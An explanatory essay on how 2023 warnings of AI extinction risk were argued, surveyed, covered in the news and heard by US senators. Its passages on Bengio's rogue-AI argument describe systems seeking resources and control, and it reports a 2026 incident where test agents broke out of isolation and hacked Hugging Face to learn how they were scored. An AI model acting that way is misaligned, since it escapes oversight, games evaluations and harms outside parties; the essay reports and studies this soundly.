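Hinton gave Metz three warnings. The first was that a flood of false text, photos and videos would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true. The second was the loss of routine office jobs, and the third, further off, was a threat to humanity. Hinton feared that systems would pick up unexpected behaviour from their data while people increasingly let them write and run their own code. He thought companies shouldn't build larger systems until they knew whether they could control them, and he doubted that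 any treaty would hold, because a laboratory can train a model in secret far more easily than a country can build a bomb. Marcus had been saying something close to the first warning since December, but now it came from a man whose own work had made the systems possible and who had given up a senior post to talk about them.

Bengio took longer to change his mind, as he recounted in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay of August 2023. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman machines. He accepted the reasoning but went on with his work, because such machines seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning, and he thought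 its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. By the time of the essay, he estimated with 90 percent confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

When Bengio signed the pause letter, he worried mainly about misuse, because anyone with a capable model could retrain it for a harmful purpose at almost no cost. Reading more about AI safety that spring convinced him that nobody knew how to make an autonomous system controllable. At the end of May, the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio wrote that he had never said so. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on the idea of doing good.

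### One sentence

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It said that governments and others should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority", on a par with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. David Krueger, a machine learning professor now at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated it. The centre, directed by Dan Hendrycks, collected the signatures. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the text went first to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and from them to the large laboratories, where some employees signed.

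More than 350 people had signed the statement by publication. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio and Russell, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and Hinton's former student, also signed, as did professors in China, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Congressman Ted Lieu. Musk and Meta's leaders, including LeCun, were not among the signatories.

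Hendrycks kept the sentence short because, he told Roose, a menu of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message, and he wanted people who disagreed about remedies to be able to sign together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it even though it had no technical detail, which he had faulted the pause letter for lacking. Meyer (2023) argued in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that the sentence served the companies by making their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. TNW's *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (2023) also noted that many of those raising the alarm were resisting rules that might hurt their businesses. But two weeks earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for government intervention and supported licences for the largest models. His signature alone can't show whether he was sincere,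 self-interested or both.

The one-sentence statement spread more widely than the researchers' long papers, partly for practical reasons. Newspapers could print it in full. It was newsworthy because the signatories included the heads of three companies racing to build the technology they were warning about. Readers could picture a pandemic or a nuclear war more easily than a skewed training set. And because the statement proposed no remedy, critics could not dismiss it as unworkable, as they had the pause. By contrast, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was 14 pages long and mainly recommended changes in how researchers work.

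The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also made it safer for researchers to discuss extinction with one another. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the subject had been taboo for most of his career and that colleagues feared for their jobs if they raised it. One declared aim of the statement was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. Once Hinton and Bengio had signed, a junior researcher risked much less by agreeing with them.

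A writer for CNN's media newsletter complained that most outlets had treated the statement as just another headline and that some had left it off their home pages. Much of its later fame came from people repeating it, including officials who quoted it in the following months.

### What AI researchers as a group believed

A list of 350 volunteers is poor evidence of what many thousands of researchers believe. A more impressive figure was circulating in the spring of 2023, when it was said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity. It came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which received 738 replies. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell), pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question behind the figure.

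In late 2023, AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. It asked them how likely AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered the main version of this question gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. When the question covered only the next hundred years, the mean was 14.4 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Depending on the wording, 37.8 to 51.4 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome that bad, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

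So the signatories of May 2023 were not a fringe, but the typical researcher thought catastrophe unlikely. The survey question also grouped disempowerment with extinction, and someone who fears that machines will make every important decision may not expect anyone to die. Nobody has a track record of forecasting such events, so the survey measures how worried researchers were but cannot show whether they were right.

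Later surveys have looked more at the reasons for the disagreement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. He found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources. The experts who knew least about such ideas worried least. Field took this as a sign that unfamiliarity makes people complacent, but it may be that people who are already worried read more about the risks. Many experts are also optimistic about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56 percent of 1,013 American AI experts expected it to be good for the country over the next 20 years.

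*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, using nearly the same question AI Impacts had asked researchers. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the researchers. Capabilities had advanced between the two surveys, but people who attend an event about extinction are also a worried group to begin with.

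### The argument, step by step

Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* set out the case in May 2023 as a chain of hypotheses and claims, so that critics could say which link was weak.

The argument starts from the premise that the brain is a biological machine and that nothing known to science prevents people from building another machine with the same abilities. A computer with human-level learning would soon outperform a human, because thousands of copies could study different things and pool what they learn. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, while connected computers exchange trillions of model parameters. The recent models had persuaded Bengio that such machines were much closer than he had thought.

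Engineers already train systems to pursue goals by rewarding success, but they can reward only what they manage to specify, which is seldom exactly what they want. Bengio compared such systems to corporations. Society wants useful goods, so it tells companies to maximise profit within the law, and some then pollute and pay the fine, or lobby to change the law. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer people in the way, so a capable system may seek both without anyone intending it. Bengio imagined an AI, told to fix the climate, that designs a deadly virus because people cause the warming. He wrote that nobody had found a method that reliably prevents such behaviour.

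The last step in the argument is that competition rewards companies and armies preparing for cyberwar for giving their AI systems more freedom to act, and those that hold back may lose. Even if careful laboratories learned how to give their systems safe goals, one malicious person who knew how to build a dangerous system could do so on purpose.

Bengio claimed that such a system *could* be built, and left open how likely that was. In a later essay, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, invited experts to work out the odds for themselves from four probabilities:

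- A: within ten years, a midsize company can afford to build a superhuman AI.
- B: given A, someone deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: existing defences protect us anyway.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. If A is 50 percent likely, B 20 percent, C 50 percent and D 80 percent, the risk is 6 percent. If D is 99 percent likely instead, the risk falls to 0.3 percent. Two people who disagree only about society's defences can therefore reach estimates that differ twentyfold.

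### Objections and replies

LeCun disputed the first step in this argument. In 2023 he held that language models had no real grasp of the world, that human-level AI was not close, and that designing safeguards for it was like trying to make jet airliners safe before anyone had invented the jet engine. Bengio admitted that he had thought the same until ChatGPT, but replied that with more than 100 million people using it, the field was well past the Wright brothers. He granted that some unseen obstacle might remain, but would not bet on one. Progress since then has favoured Bengio's view of how fast AI would advance, as the 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests.

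LeCun's second objection did not depend on how capable models were. He argued that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence, and that engineers need not build it into AI. Bengio agreed that engineers should never give an AI a survival instinct, but he argued that a system could seek control without one because control would help it do its task. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems do this.

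Melanie Mitchell doubted that a machine could be smart enough to outwit humanity yet foolish enough to kill people while fixing the climate, since a system that intelligent would understand what its makers meant. Bengio answered that understanding a wish is different from sharing it. Swindlers, for example, understand what their victims want. This seems right as far as it goes, but it drops the idea of a machine that misreads its instructions, which is how Bengio told the climate story.

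LeCun and Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The audience moved slightly towards the sceptics, but most still sided with Bengio and Tegmark.

Many critics also complained that no evidence supported the probabilities. Bengio accepted that there were no statistics on machines smarter than people. He recalled that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought it cautious to play down a 10 percent chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it cautious to prepare for one. The example is well chosen, since the chain reaction worked. But the same reasoning would justify preparing for any disaster someone can imagine, so it is convincing only to people who already find the three links plausible.

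Gebru's group objected that companies were choosing to race to build larger models for profit, and that talk of rogue machines hid those choices and drew attention from present harms. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns did not exclude each other. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) found that the two sides supported many of the same rules, and that one of their deepest disagreements was over how likely an uncontrollable AI was. Bengio's comparison with corporations comes close to Gebru's point, but the two draw different conclusions from it. If companies are the problem, governments can start dealing with them under ordinary law without a theory of machine goals.

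The link about goals now has evidence that was not available in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (2026) found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluators scored the test. The agents pursued an unintended aim of the kind Bengio described, and did so in the real world, though a break-in is far less serious than people permanently losing control.

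## What did news coverage pass on to the public?

Most people learned of the scientists' warnings from the news, alongside stories about product launches, share prices and students using ChatGPT to cheat. Several groups of researchers have since counted and classified that coverage, and found far more of it after ChatGPT's release. The coverage also discussed danger more, but only a small part was about extinction.

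### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They searched 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites without paywalls, eight American, five British and five Indian, and found 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise.

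They then used software to label the "semantic frames" in each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. In linguistics, a semantic frame is a typical situation with set roles. If a sentence describes artists warning against AI-generated images, the software marks a Warning frame with the artists as the speaker. This is much narrower than framing in Entman's sense, because it records that somebody warned about something but not which cause or remedy the article promoted.

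After ChatGPT's release, the number of warning frames rose from 37 to 845, and their share of all frames tripled. The share of frames about risky situations nearly doubled. The proportion of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose less, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, so reporters were already writing about AI's dangers before the release.

Two annotators also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraudulent emails and cheating in exams. But sentences that mentioned AI's risks without naming a specific one also doubled, to roughly 30 percent of the later sample, and these still set an agenda in McCombs and Shaw's sense.

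About 1.9 percent of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence both before the release (15 articles) and after it (100 articles). This is only a rough guide to coverage of extinction, because a reporter can write about extinction without mentioning artificial general intelligence. Ryazanov and colleagues stopped collecting articles on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, so their sample includes coverage of the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google but almost none of the reporting on the statement. The sample also excludes *The New York Times*, which broke the Hinton story, because it has a paywall.

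Scientists may not have been the main voices in this coverage. The share of references to people in charge, such as chief executives and ministers, was about 70 percent larger than before. Ryazanov and colleagues didn't count who was speaking, so their figures don't distinguish Hinton's warnings from Sam Altman's.

The figures also show no sign that reporters took Bender's advice about language. The share of sentences that described AI as thinking, believing or speaking fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent, but more than a fifth of the earlier ones came from a brief craze for pictures of what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. As coverage grew, the number of these sentences rose from 190 to 1,011, and after ChatGPT's release more of them described AI as "saying" things.

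### A mostly cheerful press

A much larger count found more positive coverage. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, counted 293,729 articles in mainstream outlets around the world between January 2022 and July 2025. They did this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament's research service. Fewer than 1,000 articles a month appeared in 2022, and about twelve times as many in June 2023. Software rated the tone positive more often than neutral or negative, and rated fewer than 30 percent of the articles negative. Economics and policy were the most common angles.

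The software also grouped the articles from the busiest months into topics. The March 2023 topics include the release of GPT-4, Microsoft and Google adding AI to their office programs, and a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could automate 300 million jobs. The May topics include Nvidia's share price, companies forbidding staff to use ChatGPT, the G7 governments' plans for regulation, and Greek officials using AI to find undeclared swimming pools. Neither Hinton's departure at the start of May nor the extinction statement at the end of the month is listed. The pause letter comes up only in April, in an item about Elon Musk planning a rival to ChatGPT soon after calling for a halt.

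The method partly explains this gap. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues collected an article only if its headline or opening lines contained a term such as "generative AI" or "large language model". The search would have missed a story that opened with "AI" and extinction but used no such term. Their measure of tone is also a poor guide to warnings, because the articles they classed as negative included reports of start-ups going bankrupt.

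The two studies are compatible. Ryazanov and colleagues looked only at sentences about AI and found more worry in them, while Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues rated whole articles, many of them business news about investment and new products. Someone who read the technology and business pages in 2023 would have seen a great deal of good news for companies, mixed with warnings.

Tone also seems to depend on topic and country. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) summarise a study by Xian and colleagues that sorted English-language articles on generative AI, most of them American. Coverage jumped when companies released new models or governments debated rules. Business articles were positive or neutral, while articles on regulation and security were neutral or negative. American outlets focused more on business, while British and Australian outlets focused more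 on regulation and security.

### Which dangers the articles described

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which dangers the press wrote about. It covers 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, listed the harms in each article and sorted them into categories. It found harms in 16,312 articles, and one article could count in several categories.

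| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses, deception and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy, discrimination and copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
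| Environmental | 1.9% |

By this count, the press wrote mostly about the harms that present-harms researchers and Marcus had been describing. Economic harm appeared in about a quarter of the articles, deception and manipulation in 18.5 percent, and discrimination in 13 percent. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, under 3 percent of all the articles gathered. Environmental harm, which Bender and colleagues had discussed first in their 2021 paper, received even less attention.

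In a test on 1,060 harms that two people had already classified, GPT-4o put about 15 percent in a clearly wrong category. The researchers reported only the six categories in which it correctly identified at least 70 percent of cases. The small gap between existential risk and content safety therefore means little, but errors on that scale could hardly explain the gap between 50 percent and 7 percent. The averages also hide short peaks in coverage. Extinction may have led the news for a few days in May 2023 and still have made up a small part of nearly three years' coverage.

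In a related paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers compared news coverage in six countries, using a list of risks compiled at MIT. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles that described any harm and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. The share describing deliberate misuse was lowest in American outlets, at 31.1 percent, and highest in Australian outlets, at 38.6 percent.

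The American outlets also differed by political leaning. Discrimination and offensive content appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from outlets on the right and 24.9 percent from outlets on the left, which is surprising given the politics of the researchers who raised the subject. The two sides covered different problems. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial-recognition error.

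In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets also mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of their articles compared with 6.8 percent. When left-leaning American outlets covered the safety of AI systems, they tended to write about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break.

### Who wrote Sweden's opinion pieces?

Unlike news reports, opinion pages let scientists make their case in their own words. Bruinsma and colleagues searched a Swedish newspaper archive for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three academics (an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist) divided up the texts and classified each by whether its main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete, present problems, while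 long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

| Who wrote the piece | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| People in industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces and politicians wrote 14. (The study's breakdown by risk includes only 12 of those 14, and has similar small discrepancies for the other groups except academics.) Academics wrote 8 of the 11 pieces on long-term risk and politicians wrote none, but when academics wrote about risk, they usually chose short-term risk.

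Computer scientists appear 15 times among the academic authors, 13 times on short-term risk, twice on no risk and never on long-term risk. The academics who wrote about long-term risk were mathematicians, economists, philosophers, neuroscientists, a physicist and a data scientist, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces.

Bruinsma and colleagues tried to collect every relevant piece in the archive, so their counts can describe what those newspapers printed without a margin of error. In those newspapers, academics wrote about extinction and Swedish politicians did not. The counts are much weaker evidence of what academics in general think, because the set is so small. Without that one mathematician, there would be seven pieces on long-term risk, and a few more pieces by any other author would change the proportions again.

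The absence of computer scientists is harder to attribute to chance. Authors from the other disciplines wrote about long-term risk 14 times out of 38. If computer scientists had done so at the same rate, the chance of finding none in 15 would be about one in a thousand. That calculation treats the authors as independent, which co-authors and repeat authors are not, but the difference is large. It is also a reason not to treat Hinton and Bengio as typical of their field, at least in Sweden.

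Only one person read each text, so nobody knows how often two readers would have agreed on which risks were short-term and which were long-term. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite is leading the debate, but they counted who wrote the texts and did not measure the writers' influence. One article by a minister may affect policy more than ten by professors. The counts also depend on what editors chose to print.

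One of the researchers, the computer scientist Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the 74 pieces, and another coder classified those two. One of them appeared in *Göteborgs-Posten* on 24 February 2023, a month before the pause letter. Its title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems".

### Did talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Many critics made Johansson's argument after Hinton left Google. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They thought dwelling on imagined dangers did a disservice to people AI was already harming. The complaint did not come only from ethics specialists. In June, a group of machine-learning scientists made a similar appeal in The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*. That autumn, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic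 Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical dangers first diverted money and legislators' attention.

The argument appeared most prominently in an editorial that month in the journal *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors wrote that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that it also lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

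The editors' claim about companies is only partly convincing. Several heads of AI companies did sign the extinction statement, but in November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. So the distraction argument could also suit a technology company, especially one releasing its models for anyone to use.

Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, described four narratives in the public debate:

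- **Existential risk:** much the same as the extinction framing.
- **Effective accelerationism:** the benefits of rapid progress far outweigh the risks, and the risk of extinction is zero or close to it.
- **Immediate societal risks:** the present-harms and unreliability framings together, with the claim that these problems are more pressing than speculative ones.
- **Balanced risks:** governments should take both kinds of risk seriously and look for ways to deal with them together.

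Gilardi and colleagues included the distraction claim in their definition of the immediate-risks narrative, which shows how closely the two had become linked by 2024.

People who took extinction risk seriously replied that nobody had to choose between it and present harms. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people who fear catastrophe should also talk about present harms. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered the editorial directly. A later essay, *Big bang, low bar*, argues from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study extinction risk, but it doesn't show that studying it takes nothing away from other work.

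The disagreement is partly about facts, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives do distract people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every group that read them.

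Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests, because a few will look significant by chance.

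| What participants rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. In the first experiment they also made people more worried about immediate harms, which is the opposite of distraction. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

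The experiment is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers stop caring about bias or job losses, but it is weaker evidence about 2023 as a whole. By February 2024, even participants who read nothing in the experiment had lived through a year of coverage, so the researchers were measuring the effect of five more headlines. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, so the ratings do not measure whether some dangers draw limited attention away from others.

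Lawmakers have limited time and funders have limited money, so they have to choose which problems to address. Those choices depend on advisers, lobbyists and the scientists who get meetings, as well as on public opinion. Public concern about bias could therefore hold steady while officials spent their time on something else. Surveys of readers can't detect such a shift, and they can't test *Nature*'s complaint about who dominates the conversation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, also distinguishes public concern from official priorities, and treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

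The known funding figures count against the worst fears that talk of extinction would draw money away from work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms and related problems. But interest in AI as a whole was growing fast, and nobody can say how much these groups would have received if extinction had stayed out of the news. The same problem limits *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which examines the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate harms had not fallen. When total attention is growing, a topic can gain attention and still get less than it would have otherwise.

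### Which warnings people found most compelling

Hoes and Gilardi's participants could express worry about every risk, while *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made people choose between them. The study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

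Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They wrote the paper to find out how to mobilise the public for stricter rules. They also believe that AI could cause human extinction, so they had little reason to want that message to fail, which makes the result more credible. But they wanted a message that works, and they measured what people found compelling in a survey, not whether anyone later signed a petition or wrote to a representative.

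The scores are also relative, so last place doesn't mean that warnings of extinction have no effect. Each theme was represented by only three messages, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the average for mental health. The test took place after American news outlets had reported on teenagers who killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots, which probably raised the scores of the messages about children.

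Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the score is low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate accelerating growth, and notice dangers most when they can connect them with their own lives. Search data are consistent with this. People in the US and elsewhere searched very little for "AI extinction" even after the extinction statement, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the reports of suicides in August 2025.

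Scientists who warned about nuclear war had an advantage in reaching the public, as Trippenbach and colleagues note in discussing *The Day After*, a 1983 television film on the subject. Many of its viewers remembered the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. The scientists who signed the statement on extinction risk from AI had no such pictures to show. An official may still act on a warning because of who signed it, even if most voters would rank the risk last.

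## Which warnings reached lawmakers and the White House in the United States?

Senators and White House officials heard all three of the scientists' warnings in 2023. Concerns about fraud, false text, discrimination and lost jobs came first and took up most of the time. The fear of losing control of AI reached the Senate's main series of hearings in July, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order in October that addressed it. Congress passed almost none of the measures the scientists asked for, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

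### A bill of rights before ChatGPT

Some researchers had written government documents before the public debate began. On 4 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the White House science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, credits Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who ran the office for much of that year, with leading the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, helped develop it as a White House adviser.

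Under the Blueprint's five principles, people should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems, discrimination by software and misuse of their data. They should also know when an automated system is making a decision about them and be able to turn to a person instead. One of the Blueprint's examples is a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis. In an independent study, the program did worse than its designer had claimed and wore staff out with false alarms.

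Most of this belongs to the present-harms framing, though the sepsis case shows that this framing can come close to worries about unreliability. The Blueprint does not discuss machines that escape human control. It was nonbinding advice, published before the alarm over ChatGPT.

Congress also heard its first warnings about generative AI before the famous letters. On 8 March 2023, two weeks before the date on the pause letter, Merve Hickok, chair of the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), told a House panel that the country had neither the laws nor the government expertise to manage such rapid change. CAIDP reports that Nancy Mace, the Republican who led the panel, agreed that the country wasn't ready.

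### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, opened its first AI hearing by playing a clone of his own voice. Software had made the clone from his old speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he named disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, fraud by impersonation, and deepfakes as harms already visible. His "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs.

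Blumenthal had therefore adopted much of the first two framings before any witness spoke. He also came with proposed remedies, including mandatory testing, access for independent researchers, and liability for companies whose products cause harm.

Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a sentence in which OpenAI's Sam Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside Altman, said that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. When pressed, Altman said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

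John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closer to the subject. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and then to name two or three rules they would make. Marcus and Altman gave similar answers:

- **Marcus** wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives medicines. He also wanted an agency that could monitor products and recall them, and public money for research into making AI trustworthy.
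- **Altman** wanted an agency that would license the development of systems above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted set safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and independent audits.

The proposals would have covered different products. Marcus thought somebody should inspect anything a company gives to 100 million people, which would have included ChatGPT. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licences were not meant for what models could do at the time, but would be needed as models approached general intelligence. A licensing law could therefore have met Altman's proposal without covering ChatGPT.

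Some senators liked the idea of licences. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without permission, and asked each witness whether the country needed a new agency. Altman and Marcus said yes. Christina Montgomery of IBM said no, because she wanted existing regulators to police particular uses of AI. Hirono said she could not yet imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal warned that companies would outwit a new agency unless Congress gave it money and scientific expertise.

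Blumenthal also picked up a phrase from Marcus, whose opening statement described a "perfect storm" of corporate irresponsibility, wide deployment, weak regulation and unreliable systems. Minutes later, Blumenthal told him that the perfect storm was why they were all there. However, Blumenthal had called the hearing before he heard the phrase.

The senators gave two other reasons for acting. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet burst into public consciousness. He was crediting the product more than the people warning about it. The second reason was guilt about social media. Blumenthal, Dick Durbin, Graham and Chris Coons all said that Congress had failed to deal with it and must not fail again. They had been working on children's safety online for years, and AI gave them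 a new reason to pursue it.

Outside groups could also submit documents. The hearing record includes a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, and a CAIDP report that takes up more than 1,200 pages of the record.

### The hearing of 25 July 2023

The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction by the time the subcommittee held its second general hearing on AI, ten weeks later. Blumenthal invited three of the signatories: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His opening was very different from the one in May. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he said that people in Connecticut kept using the word "scary", and that what held their attention was the image of a machine out of control. He said the witnesses' written testimony reinforced those fears, and he spoke of human extinction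 and an existential threat.

Blumenthal then said, "I've come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency". He wanted it to make rules and fund research on defences against autonomous systems. He named the testimony as one reason for his concern, which makes this some of the best evidence that scientists influenced an American lawmaker. It is unclear how much they influenced him, since Altman, Marcus and Graham had all argued for an agency in May.

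Bengio asked senators for three things. The first was regulation that could change quickly, with licences, independent audits, liability, and limits on systems whose risk is unacceptable. The second was much more research on safety. The third was research on defending society against rogue AI, in several secure laboratories that answer to more than one government. He wanted these laboratories to have no profit motive and to involve allied countries, in case one of the countries stopped being a democracy. He said spending on all this should at least match what the world spends on making AI more capable. He estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of a hundred, but gave no calculation for the figure.

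Russell supported the agency, licences, outside testing and an international body, and added four proposals:

- People should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine.
- No algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being.
- A system should have a kill switch that operators must use if it breaks into other computers or copies itself.
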